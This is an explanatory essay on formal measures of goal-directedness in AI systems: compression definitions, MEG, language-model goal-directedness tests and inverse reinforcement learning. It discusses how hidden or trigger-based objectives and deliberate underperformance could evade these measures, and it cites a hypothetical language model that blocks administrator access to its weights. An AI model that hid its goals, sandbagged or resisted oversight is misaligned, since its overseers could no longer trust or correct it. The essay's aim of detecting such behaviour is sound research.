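Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves in four directions through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent mixture contains four equally weighted goals, one per balloon. A device is a table with an action for each combination of the triangle's last move and what is in front of it. Each table has 24 entries, so there are about 280 trillion deterministic tables.

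When a table entry is first used, each action has probability 1/4. Once the entry has produced the same action n times, the probability of that action rises to (n + 1)/(n + 4), so repeating it soon adds little to the length of the description. If an agent makes no mistakes in T steps and each step has a single best action, its behaviour has probability 1/4 × 1/(T + 1), where the first factor is for the choice of balloon and the second is for the unknown error rate. Each step that instead has two equally good actions halves this probability.

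### What the triangle's paths show

The table gives negative log likelihoods, meaning minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigns to the path. A lower number means a shorter description.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
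| Changes goal midway, switching allowed | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Changes goal midway, switching not allowed | 64.49 | 92.14 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the straight path, the difference is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, so the path is e^6.85, or about 944, times as probable under the agent mixture. The prior odds were even, so the posterior odds are 944 to 1, and the probability of an agent is about 99.9%. In bits, the difference is 6.85 / log 2, so the agent description is about ten bits shorter. An observer who began with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of a device would end up with a 49% probability of an agent.

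The roundabout path still favors an agent over a device, with odds of about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the detour. Neither description helps with the random path. Giving each of the four actions a probability of 1/4 for 100 steps yields a description length of 138.6 nats, which is shorter than either mixture's. The posterior probability of a device is still 92%, because the calculation only allows the system to be an agent or a device.

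In the goal-switching path, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns round before reaching it and goes to the green one. Orseau and colleagues describe this path with a switching prior, which allows the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). The odds then favour an agent over a device by about 700 trillion to 1. If the agent mixture allows only one goal per path, the odds for the same path favour a device by about a trillion to 1.

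### Every planner is also a device

The device tables in the gridworld cannot plan, which makes agents easier to distinguish from devices. A more general device mixture would include every computable rule and give each a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its program in bits. This mixture is Solomonoff's universal prior, and it soon learns to predict any computable behaviour.

But one of those programs is an interpreter that takes any utility function and works out the best actions. If the interpreter is c bits long, every agent with a goal of ℓ(u) bits is also a device of ℓ(u) + c bits. The odds in favour of an agent can therefore never exceed 2^c to 1. With an interpreter of 20 bits, the limit would be about a million to 1, even after years of observing purposeful behaviour.

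Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing the universal prior on devices with a speed prior, which penalises slow programs as well as long ones. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) gives a program p that takes t steps the weight 2^−|p| / t, where |p| is its length in bits. Doubling the running time halves the weight, as does adding one bit to the program. A device that contains a planner is therefore penalised for the time it spends searching, whereas the agent description includes planning without that penalty.

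This creates the opposite problem, because everything may now look like an agent. Suppose a simple reaction rule is 50 bits long and takes about 1,000 steps to run. Describing it as a device takes 50 bits for the rule plus 10 for the running time, or 60 in total. A utility function that rewards only following this rule might take 52 bits, so the agent description is shorter. To prevent this, Orseau and colleagues propose giving each goal u a weight of 2^−2ℓ(u), where ℓ(u) is its length in bits. The contrived goal then counts as 104 bits, and the rule is classified as a device again. However, Filan and colleagues show that Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to one that also doubles program length. Under that prior, the device description counts as 110 bits, and the rule is again classified as an agent.

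Orseau and colleagues accept that whether a system counts as an agent depends on the observer's prior, and they subtitle their paper "A Relative Definition of Agency". This is reasonable for explaining why people see some things as agents, but it weakens a safety proof, because someone who disputes the prior can dispute the conclusion.

### How many bits does the goal save?

Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a score that deals directly with contrived goals. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The score of a policy π is

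> g(π) = max over U and M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ]

where U is a utility function, M fixes a prior over possible environments, and the minimum covers every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π. Suppose U and M together take 300 bits and no program shorter than 10,000 bits does as well as π. The score is then at least 9,700. A utility function that only rewards copying π is about as complex as π itself, so it contributes a score of roughly zero. Kosoy interprets the score as the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency.

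A commenter objected that the interpreter is a problem here too. Exhaustive search is a short program that would play Go perfectly given unlimited time. The shortest program that does as well as a strong Go player is therefore barely longer than the description of the goal, so the player's score is low. Kosoy agreed, and expects this version to be only a toy model. A more realistic one would also account for how much computation a program uses.

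No program can compute the score in general, either. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives a proof by contradiction. If a program could compute Kolmogorov complexity, a slightly longer program could search for the first string with a complexity of at least a million bits and print it. That longer program would be a description of the string in far fewer than a million bits, which contradicts the string's complexity.

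One can approximate K from above by running all candidate programs for longer and longer and keeping the shortest that has produced the string. The estimate eventually reaches the true value, but no general procedure can tell when it has. As with MEG, a failed search doesn't show that a goal is absent. Proving absence would require a lower bound on the length of every goal-based description, and Vitányi shows that no computable function approximates K from below. The complexity of some individual strings is computable, so a proof for a particular system may still be possible.

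Vitányi also describes a practical assumption that natural data contain mainly regularities a good compressor can find. The digits of π violate it, since they look patternless but come from a short program. The assumption is hard to justify for a network that may have a hidden objective. Speed priors are computable, but Filan and colleagues prove that neither their version nor Schmidhuber's can be computed in polynomial time.

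### Small choices and lucky rocks

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to defining agents by compression. The first is that a system with only a few possible behaviours leaves nothing to compress. If the corridor mouse takes a single step, the table of responses gives that step a probability of 1/2. The agent mixture gives it the same probability if the candidate goals are "get the cheese" and "end up on the right", so the odds stay even. Repeated runs shift the odds slowly. After 100 runs in which the mouse follows the cheese, 50 on each side, they are about 13 to 1 for an agent, and they shift even this far only because the table has a separate error rate for each side. The objection matters less for a large network, which has far more possible behaviours.

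Their second objection is that a rock in a pipe counts as an agent if "it blocks this pipe" is shorter than a description of the rock's outline.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses a definition under which such a rock would do well. The aim was to work out what the inhabitants of a simulated world want when nothing in it has been marked as an agent. The world is a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change state by fixed rules, and a structure s is any pattern on some of the cells. Bayes' rule gives the probability that s has the utility function u:

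> P(u | s) = P(s | u) · P(u) / P(s)

P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser trying to maximise u would pick s. If a thousand structures serve u equally well, each has a probability of at most 1/1,000, so the formula discounts goals that almost any structure would serve. Oesterheld's example is increasing entropy, which happens with or without the structure. If hardly any other rock would fit the pipe, a rock that does fit gets a high P(s | u) for the goal of blocking it. Oesterheld treats having a goal as equivalent to being what someone with that goal would have chosen, and holds that a structure's "true intentions" don't really exist.

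Defenders of the compression definition can answer the rock example in two ways. First, a coincidence precise enough to save 30 bits happens only about once in a billion times. Second, the rock would fail to block most other pipes, so the goal would predict its behaviour badly over a wider range of cases. But the second reply relies on cases beyond what the system has done, which brings it close to the causal definition. The objection is less serious for safety, because a network's fit to an objective usually comes from training rather than luck, and a network that steers towards harm is dangerous whether or not it counts as an agent.

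### When the right goal is not on the list

The gridworld method can classify a system as a device simply because the system's goal is not among the candidates, which is a greater danger than mistaking a rock for an agent by chance. For example, the method classified the triangle as a device on another path, which followed the walls. Orseau and colleagues note that one may be tempted to say the triangle wants to avoid walls, but the agent mixture included only goals involving balloons.

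Their formulas show how large the effect can be. Suppose the triangle goes ten steps along a corridor, turns at a wall and goes ten more steps to an unmarked spot. A table of responses describes this with a length of 12.4. If the spot is on the list as a fifth goal, the agent description has a length of 4.7, and the odds are about 2,400 to 1 for an agent. If the spot is not on the list and the best-fitting balloon accounts for only the first ten steps, the agent description has a length of 27.5, and the odds are more than 3 million to 1 for a device. An auditor who took "device" to mean "no goal" would then wrongly conclude, with high confidence, that the triangle had no goal.

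A universal prior over utility functions would include every computable goal, but the result can't be computed. If the prior over devices is also universal, describing a system by its goal can be shorter than describing it as a device by at most about the length of the interpreter, the program that turns a goal into behavior.

Even a complete list may not expose a goal that depends on a trigger. Suppose a network pursues its intended goal for 999 steps and a hidden one for a single step. The agent mixture can treat that step as a mistake, which adds only log 1,000 + log 3 = 8.0 nats, or about 12 bits, to the description length. Unless the hidden goal and its trigger can together be specified in fewer than 12 bits, the shortest description is that the network pursues the intended goal and made one mistake.

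## How can the fit between behaviour and a goal be measured?

The compression definitions need one prior over goals and another over devices, and changing either can change the result. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) doesn't need these priors. It quantifies Dennett's intentional stance by measuring how much better a policy can be predicted by assuming that it skilfully pursues a given utility function than by assuming that it acts randomly. MEG also applies to frozen policies, and it gives a degree of goal-directedness instead of a yes or no.

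### One prediction for each level of skill

A prediction that assumed perfect play would fail to detect agents that pursue a goal imperfectly, so MacDermott and colleagues make a separate prediction for every level of success. They call an expected utility attainable if some policy achieves it. In the corridor, where cheese is worth +1 and its absence −1, every value from −1 to 1 is attainable. For each value, they consider the policies that achieve exactly that value and take the one with the highest entropy, which measures how unpredictable the actions are. This follows the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume nothing beyond the stated constraint.

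For a single decision, all these policies have the same form:

> π_β(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ_d′ exp(β · U(d′, s))

Here s is what the system observes, d is an action, and U(d, s) is the expected utility of taking d after observing s. The rationality parameter β sets the level of skill. At β = 0 the policy is random. As β grows, the policy puts more probability on better actions, and at β = ∞ it takes only the best ones. When β is negative, the policy favours worse actions.

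MEG takes the β that predicts the system best and subtracts the score of a random prediction:

> MEG_U(π) = max over β of mean_π [ Σ ( log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, n is the number of actions available at each, and mean_π is the average over what happens when the system follows its actual policy π.

For the mouse that steps towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction also gives that step a probability of 0.8. The formula gives it a probability of e^β / (e^β + e^−β), so e^(2β) equals 4 and β is log 2, about 0.69. The average log probability of the mouse's steps is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random prediction scores log ½ = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For the mouse that always steps towards the cheese, β is infinite, the prediction scores 0, and the MEG is 0.69.

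These numbers measure evidence for skilled pursuit of the goal over random movement. Across 100 independent runs, the 0.8 mouse accumulates 19.3 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 235 million to 1.

When earlier decisions affect later ones, U(d, s) gives way to a value that the algorithm computes backwards from the last step:

> Q_t(d | s) = mean [ U_t + (1/β) · log Σ_d′ exp(β · Q_t+1(d′ | s′)) ]

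The second term is the value of the next situation s′ to an agent that will go on choosing with the same imperfect skill. The right β is easy to find for a known utility function in a Markov decision process. The algorithm compares the utility that the real policy earns with the utility that the predicted policy earns, and raises β if the real one earns more. For the 0.8 mouse it starts at β = 0, where the predicted mouse earns 0 and the real one 0.6. With a step size of 1, β rises to 0.6, where the predicted mouse earns 0.54, then to 0.66, and settles at 0.69. The algorithm cannot get stuck at a wrong value, because the accuracy of the prediction has only one peak as β varies. It doesn't need a causal graph, but it requires running different policies in the environment, so recordings of the system's behaviour are not enough.

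### The score depends on the variable

The mouse that always steps right counts as aimless or perfectly goal-directed, depending on the variable. With the cheese on either side equally often, it scored 0 for cheese and 0.69 for ending up on the right. The score for cheese is 0 because the mouse approaches the cheese in half of the runs. A prediction that gives this a probability of p scores ½ log p + ½ log(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½, so no prediction beats the random one.

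When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score that any function in a chosen class achieves. In the third version, which is for claims about particular target variables, the class contains every utility function of those variables.

The targets may also have to include things the system cannot influence. A mouse that hears "left" or "right" at random and always obeys will end up on the left half of the time, so its MEG towards position alone is 0. If the targets include both the position and the instruction, a utility function can reward a match between them, and the MEG is 0.69. Language models also follow instructions, so a test that leaves the instructions out of the targets can badly underestimate how goal-directed they are.

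Adding a target never lowers the score, since every function of the smaller set is also a function of the larger one. But if the targets include everything, the score can't distinguish between deterministic policies, because the targets then include the system's own actions, for which every such policy gets the maximum score.

### Scale, bounds and influence

MacDermott and colleagues prove three basic properties of MEG. The first is that multiplying a utility function by any number other than zero, or adding a constant to it, leaves the MEG unchanged. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers a utility function from behaviour, has a similar formula without this property. With β fixed at 1, that formula gives a score of −0.13 for the mouse that always gets the cheese. Doubling the utilities raises the score to −0.018, so the mouse seems more strongly directed at the cheese even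 though its behaviour hasn't changed. MEG avoids this by refitting β, which halves when the utilities double.

But the multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese has the same MEG of 0.69 as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. This is a problem for the claim that a network has no hidden objective, because that claim exempts the intended utility function U* and its near equivalents. If "equivalent" means "has the same MEG", the exemption also covers the exact opposite of U*, and a network that reliably defeats its designers' purpose would be judged to have no hidden objective. MacDermott and colleagues mention a simple fix, which is to make the score negative when a policy achieves less utility than random behaviour would.

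Second, MEG lies between 0 and the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A random policy scores 0. A policy reaches the maximum if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. Larger problems have a higher maximum because they give more opportunities to observe evidence of goal-directedness.

The third is that a system scores 0 for anything it cannot causally affect. Every policy then earns the same expected utility, so the most random way to earn it is to act at random. Assuming the goal therefore gives the same prediction as assuming random behaviour, and is no more accurate.

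### Means can score as high as ends

A system that pursues an outcome usually has to bring about other things first. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals, which are means that look just like ends. Suppose the variables S screen off the decisions D from the outcome T, meaning that anyone who knows S learns nothing more about T from D. Then:

> MEG_T(D) ≤ MEG_S(D)

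For example, suppose a mouse finds cheese with probability 0.9 if it goes right and 0.2 if it goes left. If cheese has utility +1 and its absence −1, the average utility is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on the right and 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on the left. These two numbers define a utility function of position. Every policy has the same expected utility under this function as under the original function of cheese, so any prediction that can be made from the cheese function can also be made from the position function. The general proof uses the same construction, giving each value of S the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it. A mouse that wants only cheese, and so always goes right, therefore gets 0.69 for position as well as for cheese.

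MEG can even be higher for a means than for the end it serves. Suppose there are three squares, two of them with cheese, and the mouse always goes to the same one of those two. A prediction based on cheese can at best give each of the two a probability of ½, so the MEG for cheese is log 3 − log 2 = 0.41. The MEG for position is log 3 = 1.10, because a function of position can single out the square the mouse goes to.

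A claim that a network has no goal besides the intended one must allow for this, or no competent network will satisfy it. The claim has to exempt any set of variables through which the network's decisions affect the intended outcome, and some of those variables may be the ones that worry people. If an AI bookkeeper can pay bills only through access to a bank account, its score for having access will be at least as high as its score for paying bills. The high score is then no evidence of a hidden objective, but a test that exempts access would also miss a bookkeeper that seeks access for its own sake. Distinguishing the two bookkeepers requires a situation in which access no longer helps to pay bills. Kenton and colleagues use similar interventions to separate what the mouse on the ice wants from what it merely responds to.

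The theorem does not cover every means to a goal. If the cheese can be on either side, the mouse's position alone does not determine whether it eats, and a mouse that follows the cheese scores 0 for position. An instrumental goal shows up in this way only if the system uses the same means in all circumstances.

The inequality can also be used in reverse, to rule goals out. If the score for S is below the tolerance, so is the score for every outcome that S screens off, including outcomes nobody has listed. For decisions made today, a low score for the complete state of the world tomorrow would rule out any goal about next week. But a system that does useful work today will almost certainly have a high score for that state.

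### Two experiments in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried their algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right one, but the squares between them are a cliff. Wind pushes the agent an extra square up with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. The researchers calculated the MEG for this reward and also searched for a better-fitting utility function, using a small neural network that assigns a utility to each square.

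The first experiment made a good policy worse by having it act at random with probability ε. When ε was 0.1, the MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best function the search found. At 0.5 the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and by 0.7 both were at most 0.1. This is expected, since a nearly random policy doesn't look directed at anything.

The low score for the true reward at ε = 0.1 is more surprising, because the fully optimal policy scores 37.8. This is probably because MEG compares behaviour with a model in which mistakes are rarer when they lose more reward, whereas these policies err as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. For example, suppose a mouse makes two separate choices, one between food worth 1 and nothing, and the other between food worth 10 and nothing, and chooses correctly 90% of the time in both. Its MEG would be 0.74 if the two foods were worth the same, but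 it is only 0.46 here because no single β fits both choices. A network that pursues a hidden objective can therefore score low on that objective's utility function if its errors don't follow the pattern in MEG's model.

In the second experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and down the right-hand column. They measured an optimal policy each time.

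| Length of goal region | MEG for the true reward | Highest MEG the search found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the system was trying to reach it. The scores in the last column stay high because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy's behaviour better than the true reward does.

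With a goal region of length four, the policy does exactly what it is rewarded for, but it scores nearly twice as high for a narrower goal as for the intended one. An auditor who took the best-fitting function to be the network's real goal would report an unintended objective in a faultless network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, by the philosophers Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard, describes the general difficulty that one can usually state a more specific version of any goal, such as winning a tennis match by a certain margin instead of just winning it.

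### Why the search gives the wrong bound

The first row of the table shows that the search can also miss the best utility function. The true reward scores 37.8, but the best function the search found scored only 34.3 on average (plus or minus 2.6), although the search should have been able to represent the true reward. When the hypothesis class is a neural network, improving the utility function step by step can end at a function that no small change improves, even though a very different function would score higher. The search's result is therefore a lower bound on the true MEG. If researchers also have to estimate expected utilities from samples, as they would in most large environments, the lower bound is also approximate.

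If the hypothesis class is a short list of known functions, the algorithm can provide the upper bound required for a proof of absence. It converges on the best β for each function, so one can run it on every function and take the highest score. But a short list may omit the goal in question.

One upper bound on the MEG holds for all utility functions. No prediction of a policy can score better on average than the policy's own probabilities, so the MEG cannot exceed their score. A mouse that goes right 55% of the time, whatever it sees, has a MEG of at most 0.005 per step for any goal. For a mouse that always goes right, the bound is 0.69, the maximum possible, so it excludes nothing. This method can therefore rule out significant goal-directedness in systems that behave almost at random, but not in competent ones.

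Even an exact score covers only the situations where the system was measured. Two mice could follow identical rules except at the start, where one enters an empty room and the other enters a maze with a hundred two-way junctions on the way to some cheese. The first can score at most 0.69, because only one of its steps matters, while the second can score about 70. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that almost identical policies can therefore receive arbitrarily different scores, and they present MEG as a measure of the evidence that certain variables provide. A rare trigger that never occurs during measurement contributes nothing to the score.

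They suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might separate true goals from ones that merely fit the observed behaviour, but leave this to future work. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal.

### Mazes without cheese

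Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on cases where success doesn't depend on what the system does. In the first, the maze contains no cheese, so every strategy is equally good and wandering looks the same as searching for cheese. They conclude that the definition is too permissive unless qualified, because it counts any agent as goal-directed towards anything the agent can't influence. In the second, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In the third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

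The no-influence result answers most of this. Without cheese, the mouse cannot affect whether it eats, so its MEG for cheese is 0 however it moves. The stone also scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the result may cover the stone but doubt that it covers the black hole, because one can model the mouse's choices as leading to different states that happen to have the same utility. The answer would then depend on how the modeller sets up the problem.

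The proof holds despite this objection, because it requires only that all policies earn the same expected utility. If every route leads into the black hole and only the black hole counts towards utility, the MEG is 0 no matter how many states lie along the way. If the modeller makes the route itself a target, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69, but that score measures goal-directedness towards going left, not towards collecting black holes.

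Their remaining objection is that a score of 0 does not distinguish a mouse that longs for cheese from one that has no interest in it. In a maze without cheese, no mouse can score above 0, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. This matters more for safety than the case of the stone does. Rajcic and Søgaard compare the mouse to a language model that tries to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. If the model were tested on a server where it could not affect anyone's access, its MEG for blocking access would be exactly 0, and we could not infer from that score what it would do if it had the means.

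They also describe two mice that smell the same cheese, watch each other and move at the same time. Each mouse's decision depends on the other's, so the causal graph contains a loop, which MEG does not allow. Game theory can handle this by computing equilibria, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the modeller must decide in advance whether the mice compete or cooperate. Similar problems arise for AI systems that work with people and with other AI systems.

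### Does a language model use all of its abilities?

Like other behavioural tests, MEG cannot separate a lack of ability from a lack of trying. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt, Cristina Gârbacea and colleagues do so with a ratio:

> GD = (actual − random) / (full ability − random)

Each term is an average score on a task, and "full ability" is the score the model could have reached by fully using its abilities. A GD of 1 means the model fully used its abilities, even if it did the task badly, and a GD of 0 means it did no better than chance.

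The tasks involve toy blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. To estimate the model's full ability, the researchers first asked it only to determine the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of this size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

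With four blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the tallest pair is 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm but averages only 16.5 cm. Its GD is then (16.5 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.83. The 0.2 cm between 16.8 and 17 does not lower its GD, because it reflects a lack of ability.

A second task gives the model the blocks' heights and asks for two towers as equal in height as possible. A third also requires the model to build the towers, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes interrupts the work. The last task combines all of these. The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, using three, four and five blocks and 30 runs for each setting.

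Models fell short of their abilities especially when gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse.

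The ranking of the models was similar across the four tasks and mostly similar in a separate test, in which the researchers knocked down a tower of 15 blocks and recorded whether the model rebuilt it. They take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They also found that, for the Gemini models, longer conversations were not the main cause of the poorer results.

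Thomas Kwa, in an online comment headed *GDM paper*, objected that the test was already nearly saturated. Kwa put Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, which leaves little room to tell whether later models are more goal-directed. Kwa also noted that the method works only if researchers can calculate a task's results from separate subtasks, but thought it could help detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests).

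The measure covers only the goal in the prompt. The researchers point out that training may also have taught models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measuring. A low score may therefore reflect another objective. A high score is weaker evidence that there is none, because an objective that doesn't affect performance on the task would leave the score at 1. The score would also stay at 1 if a model held back as much on the subtasks as on the full task, since the researchers would underestimate its ability by the same amount.

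*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addressed the problem of ability by testing GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with public weights. The model had to navigate fully visible grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Its moves were less accurate on larger grids and those with more walls, but rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. The researchers also used a classifier to decode the model's internal representation of each grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one. MEG would count such moves against the model's goal-directedness because it evaluates them on the real grid.

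Other mistakes suggested that the model was drawn to something besides the goal. In one set of grids, the researchers placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training data that keys bring progress in games, and that this sometimes competed with the instruction. About 97% of its moves were still optimal, so wrong moves towards the key made up only about 2% of all moves and would barely change an average score. The pull was much clearer when two equally short routes led to the goal and one had a key on it. The model then collected the key in 67% of runs.

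## Can behaviour alone show which goal a system has?

The language model that picked up a useless key may have had the key as a goal, or it may have been trying only to reach the exit and wrongly expected the key to help. Its moves fit both explanations. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have worked on this problem since the field began, by asking which reward functions could have produced a given policy. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the total utility is the sum of these numbers, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step of delay.

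### Every policy suits an indifferent agent

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In every state, the policy's action must lead to at least as much expected reward as any other action. If the reward is the same whatever happens, every policy meets this condition. For a mouse that always chooses the right-hand of two squares, the condition is only that the right-hand square gives at least as much reward as the left. Half of all possible pairs of rewards satisfy it, including every pair in which the two squares give the same reward.

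*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates the ambiguity about an agent's goal that more observation can remove from the ambiguity that it can't. Observation can never reveal the units of a reward, which don't matter. It also can't rule out a constant reward, because an indifferent agent may happen to behave exactly like one with a goal. But observing the agent in a second environment can often decide between two goals that both fit its behaviour in the first.

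Behaviour can rule out indifference if we assume something about how agents make mistakes. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that constant rewards can't explain arbitrary behaviour in the maximum entropy framework. An indifferent agent, whose reward is constant, acts at random in that framework, so a mouse that reliably follows the cheese is not indifferent.

### Utility functions over whole histories

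As with the bottle cap, one can always construct a reward function that rewards whatever a policy does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that this also works for systems with memory, because the "state" can include everything that has happened so far. Any behaviour therefore maximises some utility function over whole histories.

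Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this fact on the Alignment Forum in 2018 to dispute the common argument that coherence theorems imply very capable AI systems must pursue goals. The best known of these theorems, by von Neumann and Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility. Shah replied that a robot that only twitches also maximises expected utility, if its utility function rewards histories full of twitching.

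The usual example of incoherence is an agent that pays a little to swap an apple for a pear, the pear for a plum and the plum for the original apple. It ends up with the same fruit and less money. This is a mistake if the agent cares only about the fruit and money it ends up with, but not if it values swapping. The theorems therefore restrict behaviour only if we also assume what the agent's preferences are about. Katja Grace replied in 2021 that systems with inconsistent preferences may still become more goal-directed over time, because they have reasons to reform themselves and their owners have reasons to repair them. That may be true, but a claim about how systems change doesn't help anyone infer a goal from a given record of behaviour.

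Any policy maximises some utility function, so claiming only that a system maximises one is uninformative. The claim that a system is steering a particular variable, such as a bank balance, is informative, because a utility function of the balance alone can't reproduce every policy. MacDermott and colleagues likewise restrict the variables a utility function can depend on, which keeps their measure of goal-directedness, MEG, from becoming trivial.

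### Opposite goals that produce the same acts

So far we have assumed that the agent is competent, or at least makes mistakes of a known kind. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases and errors. The observer knows the complete policy π and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

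Suppose the corridor mouse follows the cheese, which is now on the left. At least three pairs explain its step:

| Planner | Reward for stepping left | Reward for stepping right | Step taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | +1 | −1 | left |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | +1 | left |
| Follows the cheese regardless of reward | 0 | 0 | left |

The mouse in the second row hates cheese and always chooses the option it likes least. If the cheese moves to the right, the rewards swap and all three mice step right. No change to the maze can distinguish the mice, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behaviour the same in every maze. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is a planner that ignores its reward and always outputs π.

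Armstrong and Mindermann show that favouring simpler explanations, as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, doesn't reveal which goal a system has, though it usually resolves this kind of ambiguity. The same behaviour can be explained as maximising a reward or as minimising that reward with its sign changed. A program that picks the lowest number is as long as one that picks the highest, and changing the sign of a reward takes a few bits at most. The same two changes turn the second explanation back into the first, so neither is systematically simpler.

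The third pair, whose planner ignores its reward, does even better. Any pair that explains the behaviour contains enough information to compute π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The third pair is close to that minimum because it consists of that description and a few extra bits. If the shortest description of a person's policy takes 10,000 bits, the third pair might take 10,020, whereas a pair that also records which acts were mistakes needs more information. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay. A realistic account would have to specify how strong the bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conjecture, but don't prove, that realistic pairs are longer. Their reasons are that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple recipe.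 The proofs also assume a "reasonable" programming language, because one could design a language in which the realistic pair has the shortest code.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that observers need "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour can't supply them. Knowing how a network was trained supplies some of these assumptions. Training that rewards getting cheese is unlikely to produce a mouse that hates cheese and picks the actions that are worst for its own goal, because its goal and its planning would both have to be wrong in ways that cancel exactly.

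A mouse that always steps right might have a hidden objective of reaching the right-hand side and pursue it competently, or it might want cheese but be unable to smell it. As long as their policies stay frozen, two such mice do the same thing in every situation, so the difference has no practical effect. It matters once something changes the planner, the process that turns a goal into actions. If both mice gain a better sense of smell, only the one that wants cheese starts finding it. Developers make this kind of change when they make a model more capable or let it reason for longer.

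### What several environments reveal

If the observer does know how the agent turns rewards into actions, much of the ambiguity disappears. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that choose better actions more often, with a known degree of randomness λ. They prove that the reward functions that fit a policy π are exactly those of the form

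> f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · mean v(s′)

where s′ is the next state and v gives each state any number at all. These numbers are the values of the states, meaning the total reward the agent expects from there onwards, with a bonus for randomness. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 unknown numbers and the policy determines only 30, so 10 remain free. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same limit and adds that it holds however rich the data are.

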